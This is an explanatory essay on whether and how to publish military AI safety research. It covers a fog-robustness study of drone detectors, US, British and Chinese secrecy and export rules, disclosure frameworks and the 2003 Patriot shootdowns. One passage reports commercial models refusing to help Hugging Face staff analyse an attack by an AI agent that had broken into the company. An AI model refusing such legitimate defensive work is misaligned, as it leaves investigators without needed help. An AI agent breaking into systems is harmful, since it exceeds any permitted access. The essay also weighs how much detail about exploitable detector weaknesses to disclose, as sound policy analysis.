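# Publishing military AI safety research: openness, secrecy and international cooperation

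## What military AI safety research is and who decides what may be published

Military AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence fails in military and other systems where a failure can kill many people or start a conflict, such as air defence or nuclear command. It also covers ways to test these systems and prevent accidents, deception and unauthorised use. Universities, government laboratories and companies carry it out. Much of it is dual-use research, meaning that the results can serve protective or civilian ends as well as hostile ones. For example, a description of how a system fails helps people repair it but also helps adversaries exploit the flaw. In the United States, the decision to publish can rest with the author, a university, a funding agency, a classification officer or an export licensing office, depending on who paid for the work and what information it used.

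*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, October 2026) shows the difficulty on a small scale. The researchers took 318 videos of drones filmed from the ground, trained a standard object detector on the clear footage, and added artificial fog to the test images at ten levels of thickness. They scored the detector by mean average precision, a number between 0 and 1 that rises when the detector finds more drones, raises fewer false alarms and draws its boxes more tightly. The score fell from 0.567 in clear air to 0.022 in the thickest fog, a loss of 96%. Most of the loss came in thin fog, with about a third at the lightest level and roughly 70% by the third. The boxes the detector still drew fitted the drones well. For the other drones, its confidence fell below the reporting threshold, so it would not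 have shown them to an operator relying on it.

The team then trained a second detector on an even mix of clear and foggy images. At the fifth fog level the score rose from 0.088 to 0.408, and in clear air it fell by 9.1%. The second detector also did badly in the thickest fog, scoring 0.093.

An airport or air defence unit with such cameras would want all of these numbers to help decide when to stop trusting the camera and turn to radar, and whether retraining is worth the loss in good weather. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite the drone sightings that closed London's Gatwick Airport for 36 hours, when fog and light rain hampered the cameras. Somebody planning a drone attack would want the first half of the results, because they suggest that a light mist may be enough to hamper detection. But that person would learn less than it seems, because the fog is synthetic and its thickness depends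 on how far a pixel lies from the centre of the picture, so the ten levels do not convert into metres of visibility. The detector is also an off-the-shelf model that is not known to be part of any air defence system.

### Four kinds of research

Retraining on foggy images is a protective method, a way to make a system fail less often. The ten-level fog scale is a test method, a way to find out when a system fails. The finding that light fog removes a third of the score is a description of a weakness. The paper has no performance data on a fielded system, such as the fog density at which a particular army's drone detector loses its targets.

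A single paper usually mixes these kinds, and they are hard to separate. Readers will not believe in a protective method until they have seen how badly the unprotected system did, so a paper that presents a fix also reveals the weakness. A test method can also give other people the most sensitive kind of result, because anyone who captures a fielded detector or copies its software can run the fog scale on it.

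How specific a description is matters as much as its kind. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes brittleness, the often rapid drop in performance when an AI model meets conditions outside its training data. For example, a targeting model that learned in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. This general warning is common knowledge among AI researchers and almost useless to an enemy. A
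 description that named the model and the desert and gave the error rate would be useful to an enemy commander. The American rules follow this distinction between general and specific descriptions fairly closely, although nobody wrote them with AI in mind.

### The American rules, step by step

The strictest control is classification. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, an authorised official may classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security and it falls into one of several listed categories. One category is the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security, which covers much of military AI safety research. Officials may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. They may also classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others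 produce for it. They therefore may not classify any flaw that a professor finds in a drone detector using her own money and public data.

Restricted Data is the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information on nuclear weapon design and nuclear material production secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, without an official having to classify it. The government relied on this act in 1979 when it sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb. Few AI papers come close to containing Restricted Data, but one on a model that helps to design warheads would.

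Controlled unclassified information is government information that is not classified but that agencies may not freely release. The category most relevant here is technical information with a military or space use. It covers what the government holds and what a contractor produces or receives on the government's behalf, so it usually reaches a university through a contract or a dataset that the sponsor supplies.

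Defence reports also carry a distribution statement, lettered A to F, that specifies who may receive them. Statement A allows public release. The others limit a report to narrower audiences, such as US government agencies and their contractors (C) or the Pentagon's own components (E). The responsible office must review and clear any report marked B to F before it can go to a journal.

Export control works differently, because it can apply to people who have never dealt with the government. The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods and technology. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover items on the US Munitions List. Both require licences for sending listed technical knowledge abroad, and both treat passing that knowledge to a foreign national in the United States as an export, known as a deemed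 export. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that the munitions list may already cover some of the data used in military AI.

Two exclusions keep most academic work out of the licensing system. The Commerce rules don't apply to published information or to the results of fundamental research, which US policy defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The second exclusion applies only if the researchers are free to publish. If they accept a clause that lets a sponsor veto the paper on security grounds, they lose the exclusion until the restriction ends. The exclusion also covers only the results of the research, so a controlled dataset used in a project stays controlled.

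The munitions rules have similar but narrower exclusions. The State Department holds that munitions-list data need its authorisation before anyone first releases them to the public. Critics consider this censorship, and the courts have never directly settled the question. In 1977, an employee of the National Security Agency made a similar argument to academic cryptographers about their work.

### The Corson report and NSDD-189

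The protection for fundamental research came out of a dispute in the early 1980s. American officials believed that Soviet intelligence was collecting university research, and several agencies tried to keep unclassified papers and foreign visitors out of conferences and laboratories. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University. The Corson report found that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication accounted for only a small part of it.

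Corson's panel did not ask for complete freedom. It accepted limits on a grey area of unclassified university research, provided that a technology met four conditions together:

- it was developing rapidly, with a short path from basic science to application;
- it had direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques;
- its transfer would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit;
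- the United States was the only source, or other friendly sources guarded it equally well.

Work on AI robustness, a system's ability to keep working under unusual or hostile inputs, easily meets the first condition and often meets the second, but most of it fails the fourth. Three researchers affiliated with the University of Amsterdam wrote the fog study using a published dataset and a published detector, so an American restriction on the same experiment would not have kept any information from anyone.

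President Reagan responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). The directive defines fundamental research in the terms given above and distinguishes it from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. It says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government must use classification. Each agency must decide whether to classify research before it awards a grant, and must review its grants periodically afterwards. On paper, this removed the grey area of the Corson report, because an agency must either classify a project or leave its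 results unrestricted.

The last sentence of the policy weakens this, because it forbids restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and export control rests on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early commentary in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that academics were relieved by the directive, but warned of a loophole in its wording and in the accompanying memorandum to Cabinet officers. Universities have tended to read the directive as more protective. *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research*, a 2001 handout from COGR, an association of research universities, said that the directive itself excludes university research from export controls, which is more than the text provides. A university lawyer in 2026 would rely on the exclusions in the export regulations and treat NSDD-189 as the policy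 behind them.

Agencies keep departing from the directive, so the question of whether it is still in force has come up repeatedly. After the attacks of September 2001 they added restrictions to unclassified defence research, and complaints from universities and industry led to the Department of Defense's *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008), a memorandum that reaffirmed the 1985 policy. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, the memorandum instructed the military services not to impose security-related limits on such work. Two years later Under Secretary Ashton Carter issued nearly identical guidance. The Federation remarked that it was not evident why he had found that necessary, but the repetition suggests that agencies were not consistently following the first memorandum.

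NSDD-189 is still in force in 2026. The Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025, vets research proposals with a decision matrix that it updated in March, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*. In the matrix, the Department of War (2026) defines fundamental research by reference to NSDD-189. This is good evidence that the directive stands, although it is weaker evidence than a renewed promise to use no control except classification. The directive is presidential policy, so a president can withdraw it without asking Congress.

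The US government has tightened its control of people and partners in 2026. In January the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* announced a ban on fundamental research awards to listed Chinese military companies, a shared repository of risk reviews, and work on automated vetting. The defence law for fiscal 2026 bars the department from funding fundamental research done in collaboration with institutions on the "Section 1286" list, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, puts at about 130 names, mostly in China. In the summer the department ordered a group of universities to audit their foreign collaborations by 31 August. *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, reported in October that the audits had ended more than 80 collaborations. Congress left the SAFE Research Act, a broader bar on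 funding scientists with such ties, out of the defence law, which *Washington Update* (2026), from the APLU, an association of public universities, counts as a success.

None of these measures forbids scientists to publish their results, but a proposed White House rule on federal grants might. The AAU (2026), which represents 69 research universities, objected in July that the rule would restrict how scientists communicate their findings and limit what grants pay towards publication. Such limits would be hard to reconcile with NSDD-189. Congress has blocked the rule through 11 December 2026, as Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) explains, but the law does not settle what happens afterwards. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) promises to strengthen research security and roll back the over-classification that keeps experts out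 of defence work.

### One paper under changing facts

Suppose an American university repeats the fog experiment with an Army grant, using the same public videos and public detector. The grant describes the work as fundamental research, and the Army decided before the award that nothing in the project needed classification. The researchers may send the paper, code and fog scale wherever they like. They need no export licence, because they always intended to publish and nobody has the authority to stop them.

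Suppose a doctoral student from China now joins the team. The paper stays publishable. The deemed-export rule does not apply because the student is learning technology that arises in fundamental research, and the vetting matrix expressly excludes undergraduate and graduate positions from its definition of an affiliation. If the newcomer is instead a professor employed by a university on the Section 1286 list, and the proposal names him as a partner, the Army may not fund the project unless an assistant secretary grants a waiver. Under the matrix, past co-authorship with someone at a listed institution calls for steps to reduce the risk but is not a ground for refusing funding. Both restrictions apply to the funding, so the professor and his American colleagues could do the same public-data experiment without the grant and publish it.

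In another version of the case, the student is not on the team, and the Army, which thinks public videos are too easy, supplies footage from one of its own air defence sensors, marked as controlled unclassified information. The paper is then no longer freely publishable, because the standard disclosure clause in Pentagon contracts has long exempted fundamental research only when the project involves no controlled defence information. The team needs the Army's approval before it submits the paper, and a reviewer may cut the images, the sensor's resolution and perhaps the scores. If the footage is on an export control list, the Chinese student could not see it without a licence, and for munitions-list data the United States refuses such licences for China as a matter of policy. The team can still run the whole experiment again on the public videos and publish that version, with the Army's footage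 in a restricted annex. The public version would include almost all of the protective method and the test method, but not the evidence that they work on a real sensor.

Suppose the researchers in the public-video example learn from their sponsor that a particular Army counter-drone system uses the same detector, and they put this in the abstract with the fog level at which the system would lose its targets. The paper contains no secret images and no new numbers, but the abstract now describes a vulnerability of a national security system. The executive order allows officials to classify a combination of unclassified facts when it reveals something that the separate facts do not. Under Pentagon guidance, applied research on a campus ceases to count as fundamental in the rare event that it is highly likely to disclose performance characteristics of military systems that are unique and critical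 to defence, and the contract records the restrictions. A sponsor that does not settle this before the award may discover the problem only when it reads the draft.

The outcome would be different again if the authors had no grant and worked out the system's name from a sales brochure. Classification would not apply, since they produced nothing for the government. Export control might apply if the details amounted to technical data on the munitions list, but the published-information exclusion would protect whatever they took from the brochure. In practice, the authors and their journal would decide what to publish. It is odd that the rules depend on where the information came from, because the harm it can do depends on its content, and the enemy reads the same abstract in both cases.

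Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that the boundary will move. They argue that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, and that governments unsure what matters will over-regulate to be safe. In one of their scenarios, a university AI laboratory begins to work under military classification rules and loses much of its freedom to publish and to collaborate abroad. The American record so far only partly supports this worry, since the 2026 restrictions mostly concern partners. But the worry fits the military-data version of the fog paper quite well, and papers of that kind will become more common if armies hold the most interesting test data.

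### Britain and China

The United Kingdom has similar controls, but their limits differ. Official secrets law binds officials and contractors, and export law covers technology sent abroad by email as well as on paper. British export law exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research, but the research exemption is narrower than the American one because it excludes work aimed primarily at a specific practical goal. A study of how to keep a drone detector working in fog would probably fall outside it, and the researchers would have to check whether the technology is on a control list. Britain is less strict about foreign students in one respect, because it has no general deemed-export rule, and teaching someone inside the country needs a licence only in cases linked to weapons of mass destruction. Instead, it screens people earlier, by requiring students and researchers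 of many nationalities to get a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they start work in sensitive subjects.

China leans much further towards secrecy. Its Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, lists science and technology among the fields that can contain state secrets. It also protects "work secrets", a looser category of official information whose release could do harm. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers technical data and applies when Chinese citizens or organisations provide controlled items to foreigners. Chinese universities commonly put papers through a secrecy review before submission, and China has no published policy comparable to NSDD-189 under which reviewers would clear fundamental research. Papers on military AI are still published, though outsiders cannot tell how many others the reviewers stop. In 2024, researchers from army institutes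 described ChatBIT, a command-support tool of the People's Liberation Army, in an open paper, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues include it in their list of publicly documented systems.

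## How to weigh publication against withholding

Where the law leaves the choice to an author, journal or sponsor, they must judge whether publishing a result will help defenders more than attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide this. It followed a 2019 dispute over OpenAI's decision to withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. Both OpenAI and its critics appealed to practice in computer security, where researchers usually warn the vendor about a flaw before publishing it. Two master's students then rebuilt the model to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the lessons of computer security would hold for AI, and their framework can be used to check whether they do.

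### The framework, factor by factor

An author using the framework first asks whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and tell researchers to consider which decision they would want the whole field to make. That advice suits a research community better than a government. The Corson panel of 1982 was right to count foreign sources when it advised on controls, because the US government could not decide for the whole field.

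Attackers must also be able to use what they read. That depends on whether they follow and understand the research, how much money and further skill they need to apply it, and how easily defensive knowledge turns into an attack, as when the design of a detector shows how to evade it. Publication therefore most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a result but not discover it themselves. The zone differs for each part of a publication. A new idea can help a strong state laboratory that had narrowly missed it, while code helps groups that could not have written it, and trained model weights help those that cannot pay for the training.

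For defenders, the author asks the same two questions, then whether a fix exists and how easily it can spread. More people may work on the problem once they know about it, but there may be no good fix, either because the weakness is fundamental to the system or because the attack is too powerful to stop even when detected. A website's owner can repair it centrally in an afternoon, whereas a fix to physical equipment may need thousands of owners to act. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but publishing such a weakness was normal in computer security, the field he came from.

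The framework covers only security, so an author must separately count benefits such as scientific progress and civilian oversight. It also leaves out structural dangers such as military instability and deals mainly with deliberate misuse. An appendix extends it to accidents by replacing attackers with careless users, and the main remedy for accidents is to repair the technology. This appendix matters more for military AI safety research than it did for the original paper. For example, an operator who trusts a drone detector in fog is a careless user, and publishing research on the detector's weakness warns him about it.

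### Why openness may protect less in AI than in software

Shevlane and Dafoe describe software as a field where openness works well. Within weeks, a vendor can often write a patch that removes the flaw, and computers install it over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gives little protection.

AI misuse often exploits ordinary social life instead. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Automatic detection is of limited help because attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and running one on every call would be expensive and intrusive. Large technology companies and other likely defenders employ many AI researchers, so they might have made the discovery without the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively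 conclude that publication will reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

The software side of this comparison looks weaker in 2026. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to vendors, and found that the median time from report to fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days each year since 2016. Earlier research found that a patch can then take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. AI systems now also find flaws faster than many people can repair them. Vulnerability records more than doubled in 2026, and outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26% of the flaws that automated programmes reported to them in bulk, compared with 58 to 94% of those that finders had selected with care. The case for openness in software thus depends on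 a repair capacity that Shevlane and Dafoe could largely take for granted. Lbath and colleagues found no matching acceleration in attacks, but they could not tell from their records whether defenders are keeping up or attackers have yet to use AI at scale.

The argument about social life does not apply directly to military AI either. A drone detector is software attached to cameras and guns, and its flaws are hard to repair for different reasons. Retraining can reduce accuracy elsewhere, the army must test the new version, and units in the field must receive it. How much these difficulties matter depends on the kind of research.

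Shevlane and Dafoe's worry mostly doesn't apply to protective methods. Anyone who owns a detector can retrain it on foggy images, and an attacker who reads about the retraining learns mainly that fog has become less useful. The exception is a defence that attackers can practise against. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced Grover, a model that both writes and detects fake news, found that articles that had passed Grover's filter were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector trained on many of them. A published spoofing detector for air defence radar could become less effective in the same way.

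**Test methods.** Both sides can use a test method, but only on a system they have access to, and the owner always has access. There is some evidence from software that this favours defenders. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of vulnerability records vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, while the number from third parties rose 1.6 times. They infer that owners of code have gained most from AI bug-finding so far. The owner's advantage shrinks if an adversary can get a copy of the system, for example by buying the same commercial detector or capturing one.

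The case for withholding is strongest for specific descriptions of weaknesses. Attackers may need months to find a particular failure in a named model but only a day to exploit it, and the owner cannot fix it with a few lines of code.

**Performance data on a fielded system.** The operator already has these data or can collect them, and outsiders can rarely change the system, so publication does little to get it fixed. An enemy needs no technical skill to exploit a published figure for the fog density at which a battery's sensors stop working. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire's similar point that armies keep the location of their land mines secret because they have little to learn from outsiders. The case for publishing such data has to rest on accountability, for example when an operator knows of a failure and does nothing.

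Whether to publish or withhold is less clear for AI agents that carry out research themselves. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the question as unsettled because the same agent can speed up both defensive and offensive work, and no public benchmark measures which it speeds up more.

### Rediscovery against the fix

The time an attacker needs to find a flaw independently matters only in comparison with the time the repair takes. Suppose that one rival is searching, with the same chance of success every month. The rival's time to rediscovery then has an exponential distribution with some mean *r*. If the fix takes a fixed time *f*, the chance that the rival finds the flaw before the fix is ready is

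1 − exp(−*f*/*r*).

If *r* is 12 months, the chance for a fix that takes 4 months, about the upper end of the software medians above, is 1 − exp(−1/3), or about 28%. A weapon that needs retraining, testing and refitting might take 24 months to fix, which raises the chance to 1 − exp(−2), or about 86%. Secrecy will probably hold until the repair in the first case, but in the second it will probably fail before then, so withholding only gains the author some time.

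Nobody knows *r* for military AI. Lbath and colleagues quote an estimate for software, made before AI systems began to find bugs, that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held unknown flaws each year. At a constant rate, that means an average wait of roughly 17 years, and the two chances fall to about 2% and 11%. Outsiders have taken anywhere from a few years to well over a decade to find secret results in cryptography. AI should shorten these times, but it is uncertain by how much. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reports a test of whether public models could find six flaws linked to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model when told which file to search. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so the result is better read as a lower limit.

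The formula assumes that the fix takes equally long whether or not the author publishes, but publication can speed it up by bringing in outside help or embarrassing the owner. Exposure is the time during which the rival knows the flaw and the owner has not fixed it. Under secrecy, it averages *f* − *r*(1 − exp(−*f*/*r*)). With *r* at 12 months, that is 13.6 months for the 24-month fix and about 18 days for the 4-month fix. Publication tells the rival at once, so the exposure equals the new repair time. Publication therefore reduces exposure to this rival only if it cuts the 24-month repair to less than 13.6 months, or the 4-month repair to less than about 18 days. Publicity might well speed up the 24-month repair enough if an army had shelved an unwelcome report, but it would hardly ever do so for the 4-month repair.

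Several other omissions pull in different directions:

- With more rivals the wait gets shorter. Three equally able rivals working separately bring the average wait for the first rediscovery down from 12 months to 4, and the risk during a 4-month fix rises from 28% to 63%.
- A rival may steal the result, or may already have it when the clock starts.
- A new tool can help all rivals at once, so their chances are neither constant over time nor independent of one another.
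- Weaker attackers might never rediscover the flaw and would learn of it only from the paper.
- The fix can itself reveal the flaw. Mythos Preview, working from public patches, wrote attacks on browser engines within hours, which leaves users exposed until they install the patch.

### A model in which defenders wait too

The calculation considers only how long the attacker takes to find out, because it assumes that the defender already knows. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops that assumption. It models a developer deciding whether to release a dual-use AI system's weights, the numerical parameters that let other people run their own copy. If the developer restricts access, sophisticated adversaries try to build or steal a substitute, or wait for a foreign release. Defenders scattered across many organisations also look for a substitute. Commey calls the case where adversaries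 and defenders obtain substitutes at different speeds asymmetric proliferation.

Both waiting times are exponential, with rates λ_S for sophisticated adversaries and λ_D for defenders. Commey assumes that the waits are independent, the rates stay constant, a substitute is either adequate or useless, and the developer keeps to its announced policy. Another group, opportunistic attackers, has few substitutes and gains mainly from public release. Commey scores each policy by its benefits minus its harm over time, giving later years less weight, and subtracts a one-off loss because nobody can recall released weights.

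Restriction gives adversaries more (discounted) time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S, the rate at which adversaries obtain it, is greater than λ_D, the rate for defenders. In Commey's baseline the rates are 0.95 and 0.70 a year, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. In the same framework, release adds *q*·exp(−λ*t*) to a group's expected capability by a date *t*, where *q* is how useful the released model is to that group and λ is the group's rate. After one year, with equal usefulness, the baseline rates give 0.39 for adversaries and 0.50 for defenders. Release therefore narrows the gap between them while increasing the capability of both. It can still be the wrong choice if the released model is much more useful for attack, or if opportunistic misuse is severe.

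Another result covers a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and the public gets it after a time τ. If they deploy protection at rate μ, the chance that they finish before both the adversary's substitute and the public release is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

With μ at 0.5 a year and λ_S at 4, a one-year window succeeds about 11% of the time, and an unlimited window would succeed at most one time in nine. This is the same as the rediscovery calculation, except that the repair time is random rather than fixed. If the repair takes 24 months on average, rediscovery takes 12 and there is no public release, the rival wins 67% of the time, compared with 86% for a fixed repair time, because some repairs finish early.

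Commey then compares four policies. In the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards, followed by permanent controlled access and then minimally restricted release. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, release with safeguards is best in 43.6%, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanisms, so these shares are not probabilities. When he widened the input ranges, the share for controlled access rose to 32.3%. In his model, any of the four policies can be best, depending on quantities that nobody has measured.

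Only part of this applies to papers. The defender-first result applies almost unchanged, since Commey points out that it has the same structure as giving a software vendor time to patch before disclosure. The comparison of waiting times applies when there are too many defenders for the author to contact, as with airports that use drone cameras, but not when a single army owns the system, because the author can tell the army directly. Papers should usually lead to less opportunistic misuse, because a reader must still turn the text into a working attack. Controlled access in the model relies on a developer that can monitor users and cut them off. Access to a published paper can't be controlled this way, because nobody can make a reader forget it, but a laboratory can control access to a sensitive dataset or test tool by hosting it.

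### Arguments for openness and their replies

Léveillé (2019), who had spent nearly a decade on AI for defence programmes, argued in *Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition* that the Pentagon would risk little by releasing most of its algorithms and data. He pointed out that the best teams in public contests get similar scores. In the 2017 round of ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, 29 of 38 entries exceeded 95% accuracy at classifying objects. In a contest to fool image classifiers, the top five of 91 entries scored between 75 and 78%. He concluded that a secret military team was unlikely to be far ahead, and that a rival that copied its algorithm would gain little over what it could already download. Even with the data, the rival would have to adapt the algorithm to its own hardware and way of fighting. Léveillé would withhold intended uses, which could reveal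 military plans, and anything especially risky.

This evidence concerns how much performance a rival gains by using an algorithm. Safety research also raises the danger that a rival will attack the algorithm, and a copy of the Pentagon's own trained model would let the rival practise until an attack worked. Léveillé answered that mock attacks by outsiders would expose flaws first, and that the Pentagon would update fielded systems quickly. His case depends on a short *f* in the calculation above. It is persuasive for software that an army updates every month, but much less so for a missile battery that it updates every few years.

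In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, are more concerned with who decides how safe is safe enough. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy engineers measure a risk and public institutions decide how much of it to accept. This limit is called a risk threshold. Under the strictest standard safety level that Khlaaf and West cite, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced such thresholds with general tests of a model's capabilities, which are not tied to any particular military use and so cannot show that a targeting system is safe. As a result, companies with an interest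 in selling the systems set the standard.

Secrecy is a small part of their case, but they observe that corporate secrecy about the models and military classification of how forces use them together make the problem worse. Withholding research therefore carries a risk that is easy to miss when considering only what an enemy might learn. If no outsider can check the evidence, an army may field a system that fails even without enemy interference.

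A government could meet much of this objection without publishing any weaknesses, by publishing the threshold and the test procedure and giving the results to independent testers with security clearances. The public would have to trust those testers, which is a loss, but a smaller one than having no check at all. Defenders of the newer tests can reply that old methods do not fit general-purpose models. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, accepts that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a system with practically unlimited inputs, and aims instead for a research record that outsiders can inspect and contest. Khlaaf and West would probably say that a system should not be used in a weapon if nobody can assure its safety.

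### The case for delay and restricted sharing

Authors can keep weaker attackers from reproducing a dangerous result by omitting code or a crucial step, because the less detail a paper contains, the more expertise and computing power a reader needs. Security researchers do this when they publish a proof of concept but no working attack. Companies also exchange information about attacks within trusted groups, and AI laboratories could similarly share dangerous findings with organisations that meet agreed security standards. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) notes that delay can make a substantial difference even if somebody else will eventually release the same thing, provided that defenders use the time. It adds that building the habits and institutions early may be worthwhile if much more dangerous systems are coming soon.

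Restricting access to frontier models has delayed the spread of their capabilities only briefly. Mythos Preview became available to selected partners in April 2026. Four months later, the developers of GLM 5.3 publicly released its weights. In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM 5.3 produced complete working attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues conclude that restriction delays the spread of such capabilities by only months. A few months may be enough to patch a browser but not to refit an air defence system. However, a flaw in a particular weapon may stay secret longer than a general capability because fewer people are looking for it.

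Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that restricting publication could also give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI, and that laboratories might cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping their advances to themselves. They propose that established institutions with legitimate procedures govern decisions about what to publish.

### Between full publication and silence

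Authors can vary what they release, when they release it and to whom. Navaie turns these choices into four levels for AI safety research:

- **Public:** the code, the evaluation method, the overall results and, where the law allows, the data.
- **Public with redactions:** the same material without dangerous prompts, weights or details of attacks, and with a recorded reason for the cuts.
- **Controlled access:** sensitive material goes only to vetted outsiders who try to repeat the work or break it.
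- **Delayed release:** the authors announce at once that the work exists and why they are holding it back, and release it when the risk has fallen or a remedy exists.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate the sources that AI search engines cite, publishes its measurements but withholds its templates for generating manipulative content. It argues that firms already sell such manipulation, that defenders need the measurements more than manipulators do, and that without the measurements nobody could judge how serious the problem is. The same approach would suit many papers on military AI. For example, a paper could publish the failure rates of a public detector and withhold the tool that automatically finds the inputs it handles worst.

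Withholding code does not by itself help defenders. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half released their code or prompts and half withheld them, but in each group only four of the 27 papers took a specific countermeasure, such as reporting the flaws, limiting access to the tools or giving defenders advice specific to language models. An author who withholds an attack still has to tell the people who can repair the system.

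Vetted access is the most demanding option to run. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) outlines a scheme for AI systems that do sensitive research, in which trusted institutions work through a monitored online service. The operator checks users' identities, records what they do and cuts off anyone who shows dangerous intent. Such controls can also block legitimate users. After an AI agent broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. Commey recounts that the staff finished the work with an open-weight model on their own machines. An army investigating a failure during a war could not wait for permission, so a vetted-access scheme needs an emergency route that its operator has already tested.

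Somebody has to decide under each of these options. Navaie proposes a committee made up of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the project and an external expert. They would record who might misuse the material and how, how much harm is likely, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level they chose and when they will reconsider. A public log would list the members' names and the basic reason for the restriction. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, at least half of whose members would be new to the case. The review date matters most for military work, because secrecy rarely ends unless somebody has to renew it. The public log would need adjusting, because an entry recording a withheld weakness in one country's drone detectors would show an adversary where to look. The entry would have to name a broader category of system, and the details would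 go to an overseer with a security clearance.

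## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003 and what was published about them

After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American and British governments had to decide how much to reveal about the failures of Patriot, an air defence system made by Raytheon that the US Army was still using. Its radar and computer find and classify incoming objects, and its launchers fire missiles at them. In the first two weeks of the war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it, without hurting anyone. Patriot's software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but the case is relevant to military AI because a machine made the identification and the crew had very little time to question it.

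### How the shootdowns happened

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none of the missiles did any damage. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, which is an error rate of about 0.005% of sorties but 18% of Patriot's eleven engagements. When enemy missiles are this rare compared with friendly flights, even a tiny rate of false alarms means that a large share of shots are mistakes.

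The fullest official account of the Tornado's loss is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The jet was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. The Patriot battery's computer compared the jet's flight path with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not only those Iraq might have had, and were so broad that the descending jet met them. The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

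The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer. The RAF inquiry thought that the aircraft's IFF equipment had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit might not display. The query used Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF. Coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery, possibly because of poor communications links. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

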